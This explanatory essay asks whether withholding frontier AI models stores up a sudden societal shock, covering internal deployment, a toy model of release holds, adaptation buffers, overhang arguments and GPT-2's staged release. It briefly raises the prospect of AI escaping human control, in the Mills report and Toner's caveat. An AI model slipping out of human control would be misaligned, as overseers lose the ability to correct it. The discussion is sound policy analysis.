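# Does withholding frontier AI models store up a sudden shock?

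## What withholding a model means, and what "capability overhang" refers to

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They test each model and use it for their own work for weeks or months before any release. Some models go only to a few chosen customers, and some are never released. Withholding means keeping a finished model from public release, whether by the company's choice or a government's order. A common reason is danger, since a model that finds flaws in software can help criminals as well as the software's owner.

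Some people argue that withholding a model leads to a bigger shock later. While a company keeps its best model back, schools, employers, security teams and legislators adjust to the weaker ones they can try. The company keeps making progress in the meantime, so a "hidden gap" opens between the best model that exists and the best model the public can use. That gap can close very fast if the company releases the model, if someone leaks or steals it, or if a rival builds its equal and sells it or gives it away. People then face in one step a change they could have met in several, so earlier and smaller releases, they argue, would have been safer. Others argue that the gap gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities.

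### From training run to free download

To train a model, a developer feeds a network vast amounts of text and adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts text well. Further training makes it useful as an assistant and gets it to refuse some requests. Testing overlaps with training. Staff measure how well the model hacks, answers biology questions or does AI research, and they look for ways around its safeguards. Outside evaluators sometimes test it too.

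Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. Apollo Research (2025), a safety organization, defined it as deployment in which only the developer has access to the model, and later writers have borrowed that definition. Internal deployment can begin before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of making Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company put several snapshots of the model into provisional use late in training, and staff used them more over time.

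The models employees use can differ considerably from the versions customers later get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. A company can use such a model every day for months without leaving a public trace, because the model has no published price, no customers to complain about it and no journalists able to test it.

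The next stage, if there is one, is limited release, in which the developer gives access to a chosen group, such as security firms or government bodies. Claude Mythos Preview was at this stage in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, that certain customers had a research preview, and that the model was not generally available.

Public release means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, or that anyone can download it. Most frontier models stay on the developer's servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies, and other people can remove the model's refusals with further training.

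A model doesn't have to pass through every stage. Pistillo notes that a company's exclusive use may be temporary or may last for the model's whole life. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses "internally deployed" for any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code, even if the public can use it too. Unreleased models matter most for the argument about shocks, but a company can also create a hidden gap with a public model by running the same weights with fewer filters, wider access or more computing power than any customer gets.

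### Four things people call an overhang

"Capability overhang" broadly means ability that exists but has not yet had its effect. Writers use "overhang" for at least four situations, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The oldest use of the term concerns spare computing power. If someone discovers a method that needs only a hundredth of the chips in an existing data center, the owner can run a hundred copies right away, without new hardware. Critics of proposals to pause AI training use this sense when they warn that chips would pile up during a pause and the first training run afterward would use them all. Their reasoning resembles the case against withholding, but it concerns accumulated hardware and doesn't require a finished model to exist.

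A different kind of overhang exists in models that people already have, because better tools or more computing time per question can draw out abilities that the developer never saw in testing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for the difference between a base model's performance and what it achieves once enhanced. One of the paper's examples is Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In another, a new way of combining many attempts at an answer let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither gain required the release of a new frontier model. Such gains can also help a rival approach a withheld model's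 performance without matching its training.

"Capability overhang" can also mean ability that the public can use but mostly does not, as in a report that OpenAI published in January 2026. The absorption gap is the distance between what public models can do and what people and institutions have adjusted to. For example, a hospital pays for a capable model but uses it only to tidy up emails.

The dispute over withholding is about the last sense, the hidden gap, which is ability that exists only inside a company. But whether release would help depends on the absorption gap. If people adjust mainly by using new models, each release helps them adapt, and they fall behind when releases stop for a long time. If they have barely used the models already on sale, another release widens the absorption gap. It may also help criminals before it helps their targets. A bank that has yet to scan its code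 with last year's model gains little from this year's, while a criminal group that needs no procurement approval can switch in an afternoon.

### Why companies keep their best models inside

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in August 2025 by policy researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, explains why AI companies withhold models. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, but it also had a model with gold-medal-level skill at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition that it would not release for months. Safety testing, which Acharya and Delaney support, explains part of such delays. Companies also have a commercial reason to wait, because once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling it gives competitors the same help. Acharya and Delaney therefore expected that the gap between internal and public models could widen and that some important systems might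 never be released.

Their main worry was theft. A spy who steals an internal model gets the latest capabilities immediately, while a released model is already months old. Accidents are also a risk. In July 2025 a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI. This gives some support to the idea that a withheld model could cause a sudden shock by leaking. But Delaney and four co-authors wrote in 2026 that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. If so, withholding makes a theft more valuable but no more likely to succeed.

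Acharya and Delaney wanted the US government to examine internal models earlier, but they did not conclude that companies should release them sooner. Their essay is often useful to people who fear the hidden gap between internal and public models, but it also proposes using that gap as an "adaptation buffer". The policy researcher Helen Toner uses this term for the time between knowing that a dangerous ability is coming and its becoming widespread. Security firms, for instance, could use the unreleased model to find and patch flaws before the ability spreads.

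*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an interview study published in March 2026, suggests that labs will become more secretive. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. These are forecasts from a small sample. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. One predicted that labs would keep the full model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. In that case, frequent releases would not show that the gap between internal and public models is small.

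Some direct testimony suggests that developers benefit from exclusive use of a model. In September 2026, *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the company's model Astra. Sottiaux said Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that the gain in productivity had brought some plans forward by six months. He was praising his own company's product, and a six-month change to some product plans is not a six-month lead in capability. Still, the advantage he described is the incentive that Acharya and Delaney had described a year earlier.

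The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to remove that incentive by law. On December 2, Patel (2026) proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Patel says he hopes this would help the industry improve alignment, meaning how reliably models do what people intend. The rule would also serve the separate goal of avoiding a shock.

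### How long models stay inside, and how far ahead they are

Companies publish few dates, and those they publish measure different things. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compiles the figures below for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. The dates for o3 come from a table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the entry for Anthropic's "Model 2" comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

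| Model | Interval on record | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Internal use before the launch in March 2023 | About six months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Announcement on December 20, 2024, to release on April 16, 2025 | Almost four months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | An outside evaluator's access before the launch on August 7, 2025 | Three weeks, as a minimum |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First internal version on February 24, 2026, to limited release on April 7 | Six weeks, with no public access at the end |
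| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | In heavy internal use by August 2026 | No release planned |

Delaney and colleagues read their figures as a sign that the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, but the evidence for that is thin. The three weeks for GPT-5 count only the time that the evaluator, METR, had the model, and OpenAI's staff may well have had it for longer. The six weeks for Mythos Preview end when a small group of security partners got access. The public learned of that model on March 26, when Fortune (2026) reported its existence after a data leak.

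Time is also a poor measure of the capability gap, because a company can hold a slightly better model for half a year or a far better one for a month. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney say that internal systems "may" have abilities significantly ahead of the public frontier, and they are right to hedge. Anthropic's two cases from 2026 show how much the size of the gap can vary. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be equal to several ordinary release cycles of progress. Model 2 was a smaller step. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, so the existence of an unreleased model doesn't by itself indicate a large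 gain in capability.

The catch-up lag, the time a rival or open-weight model takes to match a given frontier model, is better documented. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. But that figure only covers comparisons with closed models that have a score on Epoch's index, and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the same table lists as unreleased, has no score.

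Outsiders cannot fill in the missing numbers themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that a public model produces evidence whatever its maker chooses to disclose, through user reports, independent research and rivals' scrutiny, while an internal one produces none. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. Some warnings do reach the public. On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources said the distance between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This warning is about control and doesn't show how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones.

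Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking, and report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that the most capable models may score close to the maximum on these benchmarks. Anthropic had the same problem with Model 2. Axios reported that the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

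## The argument step by step, with a small numerical model

A strong model inside a company doesn't hurt the public just by existing. To claim that keeping it there makes a later shock worse, someone has to assume several other things, and people who make the claim often leave most of them unspoken. Written out, there are five:

1. Development continues during the hold, so the best model improves while the public one stands still.
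2. People adjust to a technology mainly by using it, and much less by hearing about it.
3. The ability gets out anyway, whether by release, leak, theft or a rival's copy.
4. Harm grows faster than the size of the jump, so one big jump does more damage than several small ones that add up to it.
5. Nobody uses the hold to prepare.

If all five claims are true, withholding ends in a worse shock than steady releases would have caused. But the claims are separate, and someone can accept several of them and still favor withholding.

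### Who holds the premises

OpenAI based its release policy on the idea that people adjust to AI by using it. In a 2023 statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with running them in the real world. It thought a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also wanted to minimize situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right, which is close to the premise that a big jump does disproportionate harm.

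However, OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift" at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans. The downsides it had in mind were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. So even in 2023 OpenAI did not hold that release is always the safer choice, and quoting its statement against withholding without this caveat would leave out part of its position.

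OpenAI explained the theory behind the policy two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, the only way to practice for that moment is to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer releases successive models in small steps so that it and society learn from each.

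Iterative deployment depends on each release being a small step up from the last. A company that improves its models gradually can still give the public a large jump if it releases only every second or third one, which is a real argument against long holds. But a new model can also be a large advance over the one developed just before it. If Mowshowitz was right that Claude Mythos Preview was worth several ordinary release cycles, then the public's experience with its predecessor was poor preparation for it, and a prompt release would not have made the step any smaller. OpenAI allowed for such cases in 2025, writing that when a model's risks are unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company may limit the model to trusted users or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

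OpenAI's more recent statements put more weight on caution. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a set of principles. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, iterative deployment is now only one part of OpenAI's approach to safety, alongside a society-wide effort to build resilience. When in doubt, the company will err on the side of caution and loosen restrictions as evidence grows. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI labs to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up. This would restrict how far each new model can advance,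 whereas iterative deployment restricts only how far each public release can advance. The employees whose fears about unreleased models Mills had reported less than a week earlier may already favor more caution.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it stands to gain from the theory that selling them is good for safety. Ilya Sutskever had less to gain from it. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without selling weaker products along the way. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "maybe".

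Sutskever argued both sides. He said that competing in the market is a rat race that forces difficult trade-offs on companies, while a company that stays out can concentrate on research and emerge only when it is ready. But he also thought it useful for the world to see powerful AI, because there is no other way to communicate it. An essay about what AI will do is interesting, he said, but reading it doesn't compare with seeing an AI do those things. He had changed his mind over the past year and now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He believed that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what a much stronger one would be like. Once AI visibly becomes more powerful, he predicted, governments and the public will want to act, rival companies will start to collaborate on safety, and all of them will become much more paranoid.

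Sutskever's change of mind is good evidence for the premise that people adjust by use, since it went against the plan of his own company, SSI, which had no product to sell. It is weaker evidence for releasing any particular model. He hedged on whether it would alter SSI's plans, and he said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, so the question is what a company puts out first. His point was also about people seeing the AI, and a public demonstration, or a few months of access for legislators and security teams, would allow that without giving the AI to everyone.

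Patel added his own argument that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and hardly at all because someone thought hard about safety beforehand. The comparison works where failures are small enough to survive and learn from, as most AI failures so far have been. It helps much less with abilities whose first serious misuse could be a disaster, and companies cite such abilities as their reason for withholding models.

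### A toy model of a six-month hold

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on each premise. The model here is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any measurement.

Let C be the capability of the best model that exists, and let it rise by 1 unit a month. Let P be the level of the best model the public can use, and A the level that society has adjusted to. The hidden gap is then C − P and the absorption gap is P − A. Assume that society catches up faster the further behind it is:

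dA/dt = 0.25(P − A)

Each month, A rises by about a quarter of its remaining distance from P, the public model. The equation reflects the premise that people adjust by use, because only P raises A, and a model the public can't use has no effect on A.

With steady release, P equals C and both rise by 1 a month. A rises by 0.25(P − A) a month, so P − A settles at 4, where A also rises by 1. Society therefore stays four months behind even when companies withhold nothing.

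Suppose that companies freeze public releases for six months while development continues. P stays constant while A rises toward it, so the gap shrinks from 4 to about 0.9. To someone who looks only at public models, these months seem to go very well. When the companies then release everything at once, P jumps by 6 and the gap widens to about 6.9. The gap then takes more than four months to fall back below 5.

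Whether that is worse overall depends on how harm relates to the gap. Suppose the harm in any month is proportional to the gap. Steady release then produces 4 units of harm a month, or 24 over six months. With the hold, the six months produce only about 12.4 units, but after the release the gap stays above its usual level long enough to add another 11.6. The total is again 24, so the hold postpones some harm without increasing it.

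If harm grows with the square of the gap, steady release produces 16 units of harm a month, or 96 over the six months. The hold produces about 30 while it lasts and about 109 of extra harm afterward, roughly 140 in all. The case for a worse shock in this scenario therefore depends entirely on the premise that harm grows faster than the gap. If the company instead releases its best model after three months and again after six, the gap peaks at 5.3 and the total falls to about 107.

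This premise is plausible for some harms. A security team that can fix ten flaws a week can handle eight but will fall far behind if it gets forty, and a retraining program can absorb a few laid-off workers at a time more easily than many at once. Other harms level off as the attacker's advantage grows. If a criminal needs only a modest advantage to empty a bank account, a bigger one adds little, and the same six-month hold reduces the total harm. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever offered evidence about the shape of the curve, which probably differs from one ability to another.

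The length of the hold matters more than one might expect.

| Length of hold | Gap on release (usually 4) | Extra harm, if harm grows with the square of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.1 | 2% |
| 3 months | 4.9 | 14% |
| 6 months | 6.9 | 46% |
| 12 months | 12.2 | 123% |

The percentages compare each hold with steady release over the same number of months. Holding a model for a month of safety testing does almost no harm here, because society is still catching up with the model it already has, but holding it for a year does a great deal. So someone who accepts the argument against withholding has no reason to object to a few weeks of testing, and a company can't defend a year-long hold by pointing out that short ones are harmless.

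The damage in the earlier scenario also depended on closing the hidden gap all at once. Suppose instead that after six months the company starts to release its older models in order, so that P resumes its climb at 1 unit a month but stays 6 units behind C. The gap then rises slowly from 0.9 back toward 4, without exceeding it. The public sees no jump, so the hidden gap does no harm of this kind, even though the company always has a model six months ahead of anything on sale.

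That would work if the company controlled P, but P is the best model the public can get from anyone. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, so a single company probably couldn't keep the public six months behind. A staggered release is also safer than a sudden one only as long as the company can keep its model secure. Once the staggered schedule has settled, A is 10 units below C, so if someone steals the best model and posts it online, the gap jumps from 4 to 10.

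Preparation can remove the jump altogether. If warnings and access for trusted defenders keep A rising by 1 unit a month during the hold, A has risen by 6 units when the company releases the model, and the gap is 4, the same as under steady release. For the last two months of the hold, A is above P, so defenders are ready for abilities the public doesn't have yet. People keep adjusting to public models during a hold, which accounts for about 3.1 of the 6 units, and preparation has to supply the other 2.9. If a company briefs a few partners and this raises A by only half a unit, most of the jump remains.

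If development stops along with release, nothing accumulates and the gap after six months is 0.9. A rule that slows development without stopping it would have part of this effect. Patel describes one such rule, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested. After training a model, a lab would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days and later for much longer, before using it to help develop a more capable one. Patel adds that the public must have access to the model during the wait, which would affect P as well as C.

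The effect of withholding also depends on how quickly people adjust. A group that closes the gap four times as fast as in the basic model has a gap of 1 unit under steady release, and a six-month hold followed by full release raises it to 6. A slower group, with a rate of 0.1, has a gap of 10 under steady release, and the same hold raises it to 11.5. Withholding therefore widens the gap most for groups that would have adjusted quickly to earlier releases.

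The toy model leaves out several things that could decide the question either way. It doesn't include the benefits of AI models, so delaying a useful medical tool by six months does no harm in the model. It assumes that all of society adjusts at the same speed, although attackers and defenders adjust at very different speeds. It also has C rising by 1 a month whatever the company does, so releases have no effect on how fast rivals improve.

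### The same gap as time to prepare

Several researchers accept that dangerous abilities will spread and draw the opposite conclusion about the gap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why the gap exists in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The performance a developer can get for a given investment in computing improves every year, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

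These improvements have two effects. The "access effect" is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model, including for the biggest spenders. As a result, the companies with the most computing power usually reach a new ability first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals reach it later, and by then the leaders have something better.

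The access effect strongly supports the premise that the ability gets out anyway. A perfectly secure company that never releases its model only delays the day when others can build one like it. But the performance effect gives defenders an advantage that the argument for a shock leaves out. When the ability reaches criminals, the leading companies have stronger models, which they can use to find software flaws first. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a critical period. They want developers to be careful about shortening it, and particularly warn against publishing a model's parameters.

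They don't assume that defense will win. A very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling, because the leaders stop improving while the others catch up. And companies may not build defensive tools without a government contract. They also raise a caveat that favors release. Developers can miss dangerous abilities in testing, and some may come to light only when many people have the model, so withholding it gives no time to prepare for abilities that nobody has noticed.

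In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner based a strategy on the critical period. She argued against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach indefinitely, because something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to block a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, would over time have to watch more people more closely, with less success. She proposed that society treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, and do as much as possible to adapt before it runs out.

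Toner's idea can't justify every kind of withholding, because the buffer starts only when people know what is coming. A company that trains a dangerous model and tells no one creates a hidden gap but hardly any buffer, since hospitals and power companies don't know to prepare. Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay the date when the ability becomes widely available, or forecast it earlier. She approves of the present arrangement, where companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. But a delay achieves very little without a forecast, which can lengthen the buffer even if release isn't delayed.

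For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large program to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, incentives to build the newest abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this needs no AI, which counts against the premise that people adjust to AI mainly by using it. For example, a power company can segment its network or rehearse a blackout without having run the model that makes these precautions urgent.

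Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail if the buffer is too short, the adaptations are too hard, or several threats arrive at once. It could also fail if a new technique suddenly makes models that everyone already has much better at hacking, because withholding the newest model would then gain no time. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of control over AI, because humanity has long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

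*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given ability. In the toy model, this means raising A without changing P. The paper groups adaptation measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access. The company can make the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details off the web (avoidance). It can train staff and flag suspicious messages so that the emails fail (defense). Or it can plant false documents on its servers so that what the criminal steals is worth less (remedy).

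Society then has to repeat a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues note that early information makes the first step more accurate and leaves more time for the others. As an example of early preparation, they cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. They also recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, so that society has more time to adapt. A staged release combines both sides' approaches in this dispute, because some people learn by using the system while most of the public waits.

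But a cycle takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, and they worry that AI will raise problems faster than institutions can respond. A software company can patch its product within a buffer of a few months, but a country would need far longer to replace the control systems in its water plants.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more skeptical of restricting access than Toner is, though they share her main point. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind frontier models, so the urgent task is to prepare for that gap to close. They cite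 as a precedent the automated tools that have long been far better than any unaided human at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became central to defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. They concede that the change did harm at first, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan also come closest to stating the case for a stored-up shock. They write that if restriction is the main defense, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could cause instability, especially if nobody has invested in resilience. They warn that "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks." The argument for a stored-up shock likewise assumes that nobody uses the hold to prepare, but they treat this as a choice governments can still change. They accept that restricting access might help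 in the short run, and that evaluations before deployment could give defenders more time.

They also point out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. This weakens the simple version of the claim that people adjust to AI by using it, and it is a point in favor of limited release, in which defenders get access first.

### Whether closing an overhang early slows progress later

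An older version of the dispute is about the speed of AI development itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics said RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more useful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) replied that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

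Later that year, Christiano put numbers on the idea in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He considered language model agents, systems that break a task into steps and have a language model carry them out. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, the easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and a small investment could later set off a large jump. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

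Christiano thought that time near the arrival of very powerful AI is worth about twice as much as time now, because safety researchers will be able to study the systems that matter and governments will be paying attention. Regaining half a day then would therefore make up for losing one day now, which it wouldn't if the days were worth the same. If the fraction regained is 0.9, each day lost returns 1.8 days' worth of value, and if it is 0, the day is a pure loss. Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents, and he strongly discouraged people from doing it as a way to improve safety. He also noted that the fraction can't be positive for everything, because if all AI progress moves forward by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner.

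Christiano was far more confident about sharing information. He guessed that the benefits of telling people what models can do, including test results, were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any speed-up, and that a better understanding of AI could realistically cut the risk by tens of percent. But a company can publish what a model can do without ever releasing it, which makes his argument awkward to cite against withholding. He and Sutskever agree that underestimating AI is dangerous, but Christiano has more faith that evidence can correct the mistake without everyone having to use the models.

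In a 2023 online discussion of Christiano's overhang argument, a commenter who had gone to work at OpenAI said that closing an overhang early is obviously good only if two conditions hold. The overhang must be extremely likely to close eventually anyway, and closing it early must not speed up later progress. The second condition fails if impressive results attract more money, if extra time with the new abilities leads to further discoveries, or if the overhang is the last barrier to dangerous AI. The commenter doubted that anyone could usually be sure that both conditions held, and later put the objection more mildly, saying that most of the time the benefit of closing an overhang is much smaller than the harm of having less time. A defender of Christiano replied that nobody in the debate thought faster progress was good in every respect, and that the claim was only that a smaller overhang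 offsets part of the harm.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT alone sped up AI capabilities research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Another participant estimated that AI timelines would have been one to four weeks longer if OpenAI had not released it. These are guesses, but they show that people disagree partly about the size of the speed-up. A modest benefit from earlier adjustment could outweigh the harm if a famous release brings powerful AI forward by a week, but the harm could be many times greater if the release starts a race between the largest technology companies.

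The commenter's two conditions also apply to withheld models, except that the speed-up to worry about is mostly the one a release would give rivals. Christiano's overhang consisted of improvements nobody had made yet, but a withheld model already exists and its maker is already using it, so withholding doesn't slow the maker's own research. The condition that the gap would close anyway is easy to meet when competitors are a few months behind, but hard to meet when only one company can reach the ability. The condition that release doesn't speed up later progress is harder to meet, because a release brings in revenue to train the next model and gives competitors outputs to distill. A company that uses the overhang argument to justify a launch should be able to explain why the launch won't make the next jump come sooner.

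## Four earlier cases: GPT-2, ChatGPT, the LLaMA leak and DeepSeek-R1

Companies have held language models back since 2019, so we can compare the argument with some history. People on both sides cite these four episodes. GPT-4 is also relevant because OpenAI had already trained it when ChatGPT came out. The public gained something new each time, but not always an ability that a company had kept hidden.

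| Case | What the public couldn't use | For how long | How the public got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The largest version | Almost nine months, to November 5, 2019 | Students published a copy, then OpenAI released the original |
| ChatGPT | A version tuned for conversation | A few months of private testing, to November 30, 2022 | A free website |
| GPT-4 | The whole model | About seven months, to March 14, 2023 | Paid access, and Microsoft's Bing |
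| LLaMA | The weights, except for approved researchers | One week, to March 3, 2023 | A leak |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A leading reasoning model with downloadable weights | About four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, to January 20, 2025 | A Chinese rival built one |

### GPT-2's nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full one. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

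GPT-2 was a modest system. It usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage, could do badly on technical subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could be sustainable only if developers considered, before releasing a model, how people might misuse it.

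In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan to release larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The last release came on November 5, when OpenAI published the full model with its code and weights (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). During this period, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of output from three of the four versions.

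| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Early articles give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted.

The last step, which doubled the model's size from 774 million parameters, raised the score by only 0.19, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason for releasing the full model. The staged release worked as supporters of the approach hope, since each version helped the company judge the next one.

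*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI was trying to create what Toner later called an adaptation buffer. In May it gave the two largest versions of GPT-2 to selected partners, while the public had only the smaller ones. By August, four research organizations were studying the larger versions.

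In February, OpenAI wrote that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that withholding the model would only limit how many did so at first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Several of these developers also limited what they released. A student at the Technical University of Munich announced a copy and then decided not to publish it, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of their model, Grover.

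That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a model the size of the full GPT-2, which they had built by adapting the code for Grover. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and that the two students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that so many people could do the same that secrecy was useless, and that defenders needed large models to recognize machine-written text. The public could therefore download a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

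OpenAI looked for misuse throughout. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that the company monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Its partners showed that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles by hand, as a propagandist would.

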